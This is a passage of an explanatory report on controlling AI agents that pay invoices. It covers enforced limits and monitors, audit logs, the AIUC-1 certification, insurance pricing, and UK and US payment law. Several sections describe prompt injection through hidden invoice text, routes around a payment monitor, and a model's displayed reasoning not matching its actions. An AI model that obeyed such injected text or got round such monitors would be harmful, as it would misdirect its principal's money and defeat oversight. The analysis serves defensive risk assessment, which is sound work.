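The Rule of Two rests on a design argument, not measured attack rates. Stealing data through an injection requires a complete path from untrusted text to private data to an outside channel, so removing one step stops the theft. This argument is sound as long as something outside the model enforces the removal. Meta suggests removing untrusted text (property A) by accepting email only from trusted senders, but an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox would then count as a trusted sender. Meta also says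 that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in an agent's reply, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

The rule takes minutes to apply and needs no estimate of how many attacks will come. But it ignores amounts, so it treats an agent with a £10 limit the same as one with a £1 million limit. OpenAI's guide accounts for amounts through the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For the invoice agent, that is £5,000 in a day if the limit holds. The guide also relies on security reasoning and examples, without measurements.

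McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, proposes letting agents do frequent, safe actions alone and requiring approval for rare, irreversible ones. He would also let an agent propose changes to its own tools and permissions, but only a person could accept them. He assumes that the model will be compromised, partly because of the attacks measured by Nasr and colleagues. His advice on approvals relies more on experience. He expects people to start approving requests without checking them if an agent asks 50 times a day. The invoice agent would ask about 80 times a day if every payment needed approval, but only about four times if approval were limited to the 5% of invoices that do not match an order.

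### A decision table

A good test score should not make up for a missing guarantee. Zabolotnii compared two rules for combining warnings about a coding agent's actions, using 174 constructed cases. One rule added up weighted warnings and blocked the action if the total reached a threshold. The other required every check to pass. With the weights and threshold from a published example, the first rule allowed 56 of the 63 faults it should have blocked, because a single serious warning often had too little weight to reach the threshold. The two rules agreed on every case once the threshold was low enough for any single warning to block the action.

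Requiring every check to pass does not help when a check is missing. On 124 new cases written by another company's model, this stricter rule let through 35 of 79 faults. The table below therefore lists minimum requirements, and a deployer should add to them after testing its own system.

| | Payments | Account actions | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required guarantee | Money goes only to verified payees, within fixed limits | The agent cannot change passwords, recovery details, payees or its own permissions | The agent reads only the records the task needs and sends them only to listed destinations |
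| Required tests | Forbidden payments in every format; adaptive attacks that seek wrong amounts for listed payees | Attempts through a browser, a command line or another agent; attacks that misuse permitted changes | Attempts to leak data through links, previews, files and permitted messages |
| Limits | A cap per invoice and per day, which the bank also enforces | A cap on changes per day, a delay before they take effect and a tested way to undo them | A cap on records per session, hidden fields and no memory between sessions |
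| Human approval | New payees, changed bank details and invoices that don't match an order | Deletions, account closures and new contracts | Every release to a new destination |
| Grounds for refusal | A payment route bypasses the monitor, or the firm could not survive the largest possible loss | The agent needs irreversible actions on its own and no rule can limit them | The agent needs private data, untrusted text and an open channel in one session, and one leak would be intolerable |

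On the assumed figures, the firm can let the agent make payments under £1,000 to listed suppliers. Attacks would cost the firm an average of £24 to £555 a year, made up of £15 from a possible flaw in the monitor and £9 to £540 from overpayments. The flaw in the monitor could cost £15,000 before anyone noticed. If the firm could not absorb that loss, it should lower the daily limit, however small the average loss is. The firm should refuse the agent access to the payroll file, because paying invoices does not require it.

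## What auditors and insurers can rely on

The invoice firm wrote the policy, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Its auditor and insurer took no part, so they have to judge the agent from the records the firm can show them.

Auditors judge both the design and the operation of a control, meaning a measure that reduces a risk. A control such as the daily payment limit is suitably designed if it would achieve its purpose when working as described, and it operated effectively if it worked that way throughout a stated period. Many technology companies use SOC 2 reports to show customers how they protect data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers their operation, usually over several months or a year.

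A proof about a policy is evidence of design, however rigorous it is. The Cedar analysis establishes what the invoice firm's rules allow, but it can't show that the monitor was running those rules on 14 March. For that, an auditor needs logs and tests from the period:

| Control | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only listed suppliers | Policy text and its analysis | Bank statement matched to the monitor's decisions |
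| Pay at most £5,000 a day | Settings at the monitor and the bank | Daily totals, and test payments that should fail |
| No route around the monitor | List of the agent's passwords, keys and connections | Payments without a matching decision, and repeated attempts to bypass the monitor |
| Staff check invoices that match no order | Written procedure and approval screen | Approval records, and planted false invoices |
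| The model resists injected instructions | Attack success rate before launch | New attacks on the live version during the period |

The last row lists an attack success rate as design evidence because nobody can tell by inspecting a trained model whether it will resist attacks.

### Reading the logs

Auditors often check a sample of transactions, but a program can check all 20,000 of the firm's yearly payments against the monitor's log. Each payment on the bank statement should match one decision in the log, with the same payee and amount and the approved version of the policy. A payment without a matching decision bypassed the monitor. If every payment matches, no payment bypassed the monitor during the period, although a way to bypass it may still exist.

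A log with no blocked payments is hard to interpret. If the firm receives 20 hostile invoices a year and the model follows the instructions in 1% of them, a working monitor will block an injected payment about once in five years. In most years, its log would look the same as that of a monitor mistakenly set to allow everything. The auditor should therefore have someone submit payments that ought to fail, on dates the monitor's operators don't know, and check that the log shows each refusal.

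The log should record what the agent did, without relying on the model's account. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends recording what the agent read, each tool call with its arguments and result, the permissions it used, the policy's decision and any human approval. It warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps the model took. The invoice agent's statement that it checked the payee list is therefore weak evidence. The monitor's entry for that check is much better evidence, provided the agent can't edit the log.

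### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to provide insurance, audits and certification together. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls under these requirements, half of them mandatory. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a certified company.

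The requirements closest to the invoice firm's concerns are:

| Requirement | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A003 | Limit the agent's data access according to the task and the user's role |
| B001 | Test the agent with prompt injections and other attacks at least every quarter |
| B006 | Keep the agent within authorised services and alert staff to attempts to go beyond them |
| D003 | Restrict tool calls to approved functions, check their arguments, cap transactions and log every call |
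| D004 | Have outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months |
| E004 | Have a named person approve changes such as a new model or a removed safeguard |

D003 comes closest to requiring a monitor, but it does not require a proof or an analysis of the rules. Checking each call against a defined policy before it runs is only an optional measure under B006. Human approval of sensitive calls is also optional.

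Monitors of very different quality could probably satisfy D003. Three of the monitors that Aljumaily and colleagues tested restrict tools and examine arguments, yet the weakest of the three let through 18 times as many harmful variants as the strictest. A buyer who knows only that an agent passed D003 can't tell how good its monitor is.

AIUC accredits outside auditors to assess the controls, but runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. Schellman was the first auditor to receive accreditation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs.

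According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC first identifies gaps in a company's controls and helps close them, then runs its tests. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, with technical tests each quarter.

Four to eight weeks is enough time to examine a control's design and attack the system, but it gives little evidence of how the control operates over a long period. The quarterly tests gradually add that evidence. A model change made just after one test could go untested for almost three months unless the company arranges an extra test. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC has no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer should ask what would happen to the certificate. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

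### From a control objective to a decision

AIUC gives a hypothetical example of how the evidence should fit together. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool.

1. The institution sets a control objective: the agent may use only approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits assigned to it.
2. Under D003, it produces the configuration that authorises tools and checks their arguments, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. It may add human approval for sensitive actions.
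3. Under D004, an independent tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope.
4. A report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, the remaining risk, the conditions of approval and a threshold for monitoring.
5. The institution decides whether it can accept the risk. The tester and the supplier of the tool do not make this decision.

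The configuration and limits in step 2 are evidence of how the controls are designed. The call records are evidence of how they operate, and the test in step 3 shows whether they work under attack.

The example doesn't give a pass mark, and the right one depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the refund limit is £100. The agent should fail if it makes even one refund of £101, because the institution relies on ordinary code to make that impossible. If the tester invents a story about a damaged parcel and the agent refunds £80, the agent has broken no rule, and the institution must decide how often it can tolerate such deceptions. If a report combined the two kinds of failure, a single refund over the limit in 1,000 attempts could appear as a 99.9% pass rate, even though it showed that the limit did not work.

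AIUC also argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish that a particular deployment is under control. Its proposed assessment adds the prompts, memory, tools, permissions, limits, approval steps and connected systems. Under this approach, a model developer's system card or certificate would be useful background, but not evidence about the configured agent. AIUC has a commercial interest in this argument, but it has independent support from the Ghostcommit experiment, in which one model's resistance depended on the product around it.

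### Criticism of the certificate

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser calls a certified vendor's report useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, but questions how much to rely on it. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser notes that promises of fast and easy audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports.

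Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps vendors fix the weaknesses that it later tests for.

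AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt the company. The strength of that reason depends on who pays the claims. Citing media reports, Mindgard says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for licensed insurers, reportedly including Beazley, and earns commission, part of which may depend on keeping losses low. On that account, a bad year would reduce AIUC's income, but the licensed insurer would pay the claims. AIUC therefore has an incentive to be strict, but a weaker one than if it paid the claims itself.

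AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should inform an institution's judgement without replacing it. A buyer can reduce the effect of that interest by reading the full report instead of accepting the certificate. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results and checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A vendor that uses an agent in ten products may have certified only one.

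### What an underwriter needs

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should take on a risk and at what price. This requires estimates of how often clients will have losses, how large the losses will be and whether many clients will have them at the same time.

| Evidence | How often | How large | Many clients at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, settings and proofs | Rule out forbidden actions if the trusted base works | Give the largest permitted loss | Can reveal which clients use the same monitor |
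| Attack tests | Give the chance of success for each tested attempt | Little, unless the tester scores severity | Can show whether one attack works on several clients' agents |
| Logs | Count blocked calls but miss attacks that the model ignored | Show actual losses and the time taken to notice them | Can show the same attack reaching several clients |
| Past claims | Best guide once there are enough of them | Best guide once there are enough of them | Few years of data so far |

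For the invoice firm, the insurer may care much more about enforcement than about the attack success rate. Suppose the insurance has an excess of £1,000, which is the part of each claim that the client pays. The monitor keeps the total paid on any one invoice under £1,000, so if each invoice counts as a separate claim, no overpayment reaches the insurer. That leaves the possible flaw in the monitor, with a loss of £15,000 and an assumed chance of 0.1% a year. The insurer's expected cost is:

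*0.001 × (£15,000 − £1,000) = £14 a year*

If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the expected cost is £700, so the underwriter's most important number has a fiftyfold range. More attack tests on the model would not narrow that range, because the calculation already assumes that the model obeys. Tests of the monitor and records of how often similar monitors have failed would help.

An insurance contract can also cap the insurer's payout, so an enforced limit on the agent's payments helps the insurer only if it keeps losses below that cap. If the contract pays up to £100,000 and the bank stops payments at £5,000 a day, a three-day theft costs £15,000 before the excess. After 20 days, the loss reaches £100,000 and the daily limit has saved the insurer nothing. How long staff take to notice a theft therefore matters as much as the daily limit.

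Better incident records would make these estimates less speculative. AIUC proposes that institutions record near misses as well as losses, and classify both by cause, consequence, time to detection and the control that prevented or limited the damage. With several years of these records, underwriters could identify which controls justify a lower premium.

### Simultaneous claims

Insurance works by pooling risks that mostly occur independently, but AI errors may not be independent. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Lyons adds that insurers have little loss history to use in pricing such a risk.

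A simple model shows why adding clients does not solve the problem. Suppose an insurer has N clients, each with a chance q of making one claim of fixed size in a year, and let ρ be the correlation between any two clients' claims. The standard deviation of the yearly total, as a share of its average, is:

*√[ (1 − q)/q × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N ]*

For q = 1%, the results are:

| Number of clients | Independent claims (ρ = 0) | Correlated claims (ρ = 0.1) |
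|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 316% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 315% |

An insurer with a million clients can predict its yearly cost almost exactly if claims are independent. With a correlation of only 0.1 between claims, a thousandfold increase in clients makes the cost hardly more predictable. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance of a £15,000 claim in a year, the average yearly cost is £150,000 either way, but the standard deviation is about £47,000 with independent claims and £474,000 with a correlation of 0.1. An insurer facing correlated claims must therefore hold more capital for bad years, and clients pay for that capital through their premiums.

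An insurer can learn almost nothing about ρ from a single client's guarantee or attack rate. It could learn more by counting how many of its clients share a model, an agent platform or a monitor, which AIUC recommends for financial institutions. With permission, it could also try an attack that worked on one client's agent on the other clients' agents.

Enforced limits reduce the total that correlated claims can reach, although the claims remain just as correlated. If one flaw affected all 1,000 clients, the insurer could owe £100 million with only a contract limit of £100,000 per client, but at most £15 million with the banks' limits in place.

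Certification can add to the correlation. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every client passes the same tests, an attack those tests don't cover could succeed against all of them, and the insurer would have given each one the same favourable score.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy for such agents based on AIUC-1 certification. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the insurance can cover risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

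The announcement does not name the insurer or give the limit, price or exclusions of ElevenLabs's policy. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported AIUC's claim at its 2025 launch that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses. That claim was about AIUC's policies in general, so it does not show how much cover ElevenLabs bought.

The number of tests is also hard to interpret without the results. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents' robustness, but gives no attack success rates. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. Even if every attack failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate in one category would be about 0.7%, assuming the tests were independent. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If each agent faced one attack a year and 0.7% succeeded, about 21,000 attacks would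 succeed each year. The true rate may be far lower, but an underwriter could not establish that from the number of tests.

The safeguards ElevenLabs describes are mostly soft enforcement, such as prompt instructions and moderation that can end an unsafe conversation. AIUC-1 also requires limits on tool calls, but the announcement does not link the insurance price or coverage to any such limit.

A company that builds an agent on the platform still has to certify it, though ElevenLabs says such agents start up to 75% of the way to certification. Limebear reports that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. A buyer should check whether the remaining certification work covered the company's own tools and permissions, because the platform's tests cannot show whether those are safe.

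### AI exclusions in ordinary insurance

Ordinary business policies long covered some AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons explains. Insurers had the same problem with hacking about 20 years ago, and responded by excluding it from standard policies and selling separate cyber insurance. They have begun to do the same with AI.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the company Verisk that drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover a business when it harms other people or their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three forms:

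- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

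CG 40 47, an optional exclusion, defines generative AI broadly enough to include the language model inside an agent. If an agent changed a setting at a factory and damaged a neighbour's property, an insurer could probably use the exclusion to refuse the claim. The exclusion depends on what caused the harm, so a business would lose cover even if it had proved a limit on the agent's actions. Good evidence could help only before the policy is issued, if it persuaded the insurer to leave the exclusion out.

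These forms would make little difference to the invoice firm's main risk, because general liability insurance does not normally replace a business's own stolen money. The firm would have to claim on its crime or cyber insurance, which may be written for cases where a criminal deceives an employee or breaks into a computer. An agent that follows instructions in an invoice may fit neither case. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that policies with no wording on AI could lead to disputes over whether cyber, errors and omissions, or other insurance covers a claim.

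John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, called for a more nuanced approach to AI exclusions and said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports her figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her business benefits from such a finding, but it is plausible that these controls often don't help, because a strong password does not stop an agent with valid access from following malicious instructions in an invoice.

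### Specialist insurance and enforced limits

Klaimee, a company founded in 2026, scores an agent's risk and uses the score to price liability insurance. Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* reports that the insurance applies when an agent acts on its own. Klaimee promises evaluation, certification and insurance in under 24 hours. That is enough time to inspect an agent's configuration and run automated attacks, but not to observe whether its controls keep working over a longer period, though an underwriter could review existing logs if the client has kept them.

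Harbor comes closest to insuring enforced limits. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that the San Francisco company launched in October 2026 with $10 million. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes its plan to monitor every agent that a company runs, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Because Harbor would pay for the bad calls it misses, it would have a strong reason to make the blocking work. It would also have data on attempts, blocked calls and losses together, which underwriters otherwise struggle to get. But if every client uses Harbor's monitor, one flaw in it could affect them all.

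As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have published a premium that depends on enforced limits, or a policy that requires them. Nor do insurers appear to have published standard application questions about agent controls. The exposure measures that AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board would make a reasonable start, and the invoice firm could already answer most of them:

- Which financial actions can the agent start? It can pay verified suppliers.
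- How much can it move, and how fast? It can pay less than £1,000 on one invoice and £5,000 in a day.
- Which records can it read? It can read invoices and supplier records, but not payroll.
- Which outside services does it depend on? It depends on the model's provider, the monitor's supplier and the bank.
- How long would the firm take to notice and stop a wrong payment? It would take about three days, or longer over a holiday.

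The firm should answer precisely and attach its evidence, because an insurer may dispute a claim if an answer on the application turns out to be wrong. The policy text alone does not support the answer "The monitor checks every payment", because that answer describes how the monitor operates in practice. The insurer can check a more specific answer, such as "The monitor's log matches every payment on our bank statements since 1 March".

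## What regulators and payment rules ask for

If no insurance covers a misdirected payment, payment law determines whether the firm or a bank bears the loss. Regulators also influence which agents a bank will accept by telling banks what to find out about agents that give payment instructions. Authorities in the UK, the US and the EU have begun to address agents, but none appears to have set a maximum attack success rate or required a security proof.

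### The Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. It covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its AI systems have, what risks they create, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system.

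These expectations leave the choice of evidence to the firm. A bank could describe an agent's autonomy with a policy, estimate some of its risks with attack tests, and show its controls with a monitor and the monitor's logs. A bank that offered only an attack success rate would struggle to show that it understood the agent's autonomy, because the rate does not measure what the agent is allowed to do.

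The invoice firm pays its own bills, so it probably does not need the FCA's authorisation, but its bank does. According to Albu, the FCA wants regulated firms to prepare for customers who use agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also wants them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. The invoice firm's bank may therefore soon ask it for the kind of information that a written policy contains.

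The agent's supplier may need authorisation too. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information but later gains functions that bring it under regulation. Adding a payment tool can therefore change the supplier's legal position as well as the agent's risk.

The FCA's guidance for consumers is more specific about limits. It describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA also told firms, in its examples of good and poor practice, that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws such examples partly from AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out AI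 systems with the regulator's support. The FCA encourages both limits and testing but sets no standard for either.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. In July, Mills made recommendations in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026) that the FCA may accept or reject. They describe what an agent's authority should look like in more detail than the November page does.

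Mills describes a range of roles for the person using an AI system, including an approver, who authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer, who watches while the AI acts within agreed limits. The invoice firm's staff would have both roles, since they approve invoices that match no order and only monitor the rest.

For an agent to act this way, its user must be able to give it bounded consent and take that consent back. A bank must be able to verify the agent's authority in real time without asking the customer again at every step. Mills argues that a customer's earlier consent is no longer enough by itself, because an agent may act days or weeks later. Someone must be able to show that each action falls within "a valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". For a payment by the invoice agent, that means checking three things:

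- Valid: did someone entitled to act for the firm grant the permission?
- Live: was the permission still in force when the agent paid?
- Properly scoped: did the permission cover this payee and this amount?

A firm can answer all three with a dated policy and a reliable log. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the review, says that firms will need audit systems that record the customer's and agent's identities, the mandate in force at the time, the data the agent relied on, the instruction or reasoning it followed, its action and the result. The model's displayed reasoning is the least reliable of these records.

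Mills also recommends that the FCA define how firms should monitor agents, test them in live operation and intervene when they exceed their limits. A test before launch would not satisfy this recommendation, so a developer's published attack success rate could only be a starting point.

Much of the system Mills describes does not exist yet. The UK has no register of companies that operate agents, and no standard way for a customer to delegate authority across financial services. Signed payment mandates could fill part of the gap. Mills prefers to develop standards through Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data securely between companies, but he accepts that it may mature more slowly than agents.

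He also predicts that if nobody settles who is liable, financial firms will probably ask a person to confirm every step, because they can't tell who would pay for a mistake by someone else's agent. Those confirmations would use up most of the time the agent was meant to save the customer, however good the monitor was.

### Who pays for a redirected invoice in the UK

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary that the British security think tank RUSI published on 2 December 2026, describes a case very close to the invoice firm's. A tiny business lets an agent settle routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner never saw the instruction or approved the payment.

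AI systems have no legal personality in the UK, so nobody can sue the agent to recover the money. If the fraudster has disappeared, the loss falls on the business or the banks, unless a contract makes the agent's supplier pay. UK rules give the business two possible ways to get its money back from the banks.

Regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treats a payment as authorised only if the payer agreed to that payment or to a series that includes it. The payer may consent in advance, but must do so in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. If a payment was unauthorised, regulation 76 normally requires the bank to refund it by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem. The bank can take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

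The second applies to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most victims who are consumers, charities or microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million). According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), the sending and receiving payment companies split the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000.

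The redirected invoice fits neither route well. RUSI points out that the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment by giving the agent power to settle invoices. The fraud rules describe a criminal who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", but in this case the criminal deceived software. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat cases involving agents by analogy with push payment fraud, but notes that they have given no guidance on this.

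### How a policy helps to settle consent

The first route depends on what the customer agreed to. Let C be the set of payments to which the customer consented, and t the payment in dispute. Then:

*t is authorised only if t is in C.*

A precise policy describes C, but an attack success rate is the same whether or not t is in C. Suppose one agent follows 0.01% of injected instructions and another follows 60%, and each sends £900 to the same fraudster under the same consent. Both payments raise the same legal question, and neither rate helps answer it.

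RUSI draws the same distinction between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose whom to pay. The invoice firm's payee list limits it to the first kind of authority, at least in the firm's own records. But regulation 67 refers to the form and procedure for consent agreed with the bank. If the list exists only in the firm's monitor, and the bank has agreed to accept any instruction sent with the firm's credentials, the bank can say it never agreed to the list. The firm should therefore ask the bank to make the list and the limits part of the agreed consent.

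The table below applies the two routes to four payments. Its readings of the rules are plausible, but a court or an ombudsman could disagree with them.

| Payment by the agent | Claim that it was unauthorised | Claim for push payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| £900 to a fraudster, when the bank knew only that the agent settles invoices | Disputed, because the consent was vague | Unclear, because the fraudster deceived software |
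| £900 to a fraudster, when the firm and the bank had agreed on a payee list | Strong, because the payee was outside the consent | Unnecessary if the first claim succeeds |
| £900 to a fraudster whose account a deceived clerk had added to the list | Weak, because the payment matches the consent | Stronger, because the fraudster deceived a person |
| £940 to a listed supplier for a £490 order | Weak, because the payment matches the consent | Weak, because the supplier was the intended recipient |

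The list matters most if enforcement fails, because a working monitor prevents the payment in the second row. If a flaw let an attacker take £15,000 over three days, an agreed list would give the firm a strong claim to a refund. On the earlier assumptions, that claim would be worth up to £15 a year if the yearly chance of a flaw is 0.1%, and up to £750 if it is 5%.

Precise written consent can also work against the customer. It makes the overpayment in the last row look authorised, so the firm would have to recover the money from the supplier. A policy that allowed payments to any account would be even worse than a vague instruction, because it would document that the firm had accepted the risk.

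The firm can also stop further losses by withdrawing its consent. Under regulation 67, a payer may withdraw consent to a series of payments, and later payments in the series then count as unauthorised. The firm should notify the bank of the withdrawal directly, since switching off the agent or changing the monitor's rules does not do so.

Attack tests could still matter in a dispute about whether someone took enough care. Under both routes, a grossly negligent customer can lose protection in some circumstances. A firm accused of gross negligence would have a better defence if it had tested its agent and found that few attacks succeeded than if it had ignored a published success rate of 60%. Banks face similar questions under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers. Freshfields notes that the FCA has already treated weak scam detection as a foreseeable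 harm under the duty, and may do the same with agents.

### Obstacles to agreeing limits with a bank

A bank may not yet have a way to record the firm's limits. UK rules generally require strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means at least two of something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint, which an agent lacks. Freshfields describes a solution where the customer authenticates once and the bank issues a token limited in time and scope. This would put the limit in the bank's own system, where an attacker who controls the agent can't change it. But the current rules don't explicitly cover authentication by anything other than a person, so a bank might want to consult the regulator before issuing one.

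According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed secure consent, dispute resolution and liability for fraudulent transactions among the biggest issues for payments by agents. In September 2026 a group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America warned that agents were advancing faster than consumer protections. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, according to *Banks Warn AI Shopping Bots Raise Scam, Fraud and Data-Privacy Risks* (Howcroft, 2026). The FCA is working with the Treasury on payment services rules, and Payment Expert (2026) suggests that this work could include changes for agents.

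### US law on unauthorised transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects American consumers when money leaves their accounts without permission. Regulation E contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, summarises the limits on a consumer's loss: $50 if they report the transfer within two days of discovering it, $500 if they report it later but within 60 days, and no limit after that. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

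An exception could remove this protection from people who use agents. Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device", such as a card or a code. If that person goes beyond the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers, according to the official comments in *§ 1005.2 Definitions* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

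Lawmakers had relatives and co-workers in mind, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither. If a prompt injection makes a consumer's agent send $900 to a fraudster, there are at least three ways to read the rule:

- The agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the transfer and loses $900.
- The company that runs the agent is the person who received the access device. It exceeded its authority, so the consumer again loses $900.
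- The fraudster made the transfer by deceiving the agent. The transfer is then unauthorised, and a consumer who reports it within two days loses $50.

The comments give some support to the third reading, because they treat a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. But in a prompt injection, the fraudster may steer the agent without obtaining the card or code.

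The Consumer Bankers Association asks whether giving an agent access to an account triggers the exception, and what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or an attacker compromises it. It does not answer these questions, but it warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Its members have a financial interest in the answer, since under the third reading they would bear most of the loss.

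A precise policy therefore helps an American consumer less than a British customer. In the UK, a customer can base a claim on evidence that a payment exceeded the agreed consent. Under the second reading of Regulation E, the consumer is liable even if the agent exceeded its authority, so a clear record of the limit does not change who is liable. The consumer would benefit much more from a limit that blocks the payment, and from alerts that arrive early enough for them to notify the bank before the next payment.

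Credit cards raise a similar problem. The law caps a consumer's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The card networks go further and promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions. The white paper warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that lack these protections. It says the law is unlikely to change soon and suggests that the industry write private network rules for agents.

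If the invoice firm were American, Regulation E would not cover transfers from its bank account, because it applies only to accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Business transfers generally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. Under Article 4A, a bank can often hold a business to a payment order that nobody at the business authorised, if the order passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. The bank must also have followed any written agreement or instruction restricting the orders it accepts. An American firm would therefore have good reason to agree its payee list with the bank in writing, as a British one does.

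### Security agencies, standards and the EU

Payment rules deal with losses after they happen, while cybersecurity agencies advise on how agents should be designed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has taken the clearest position. In December 2025, it warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully removed.

SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't separate the two, so the centre advises developers to limit the damage from a successful attack by using ordinary code to restrict the system's actions. For example, a model processing an outsider's email should not have access to privileged tools. If the remaining risk is too high, the centre adds, the task may not suit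 a language model.

This advice favours enforced limits and gives the approver little reason to rely on a low attack success rate. Measurement still has some use, because someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

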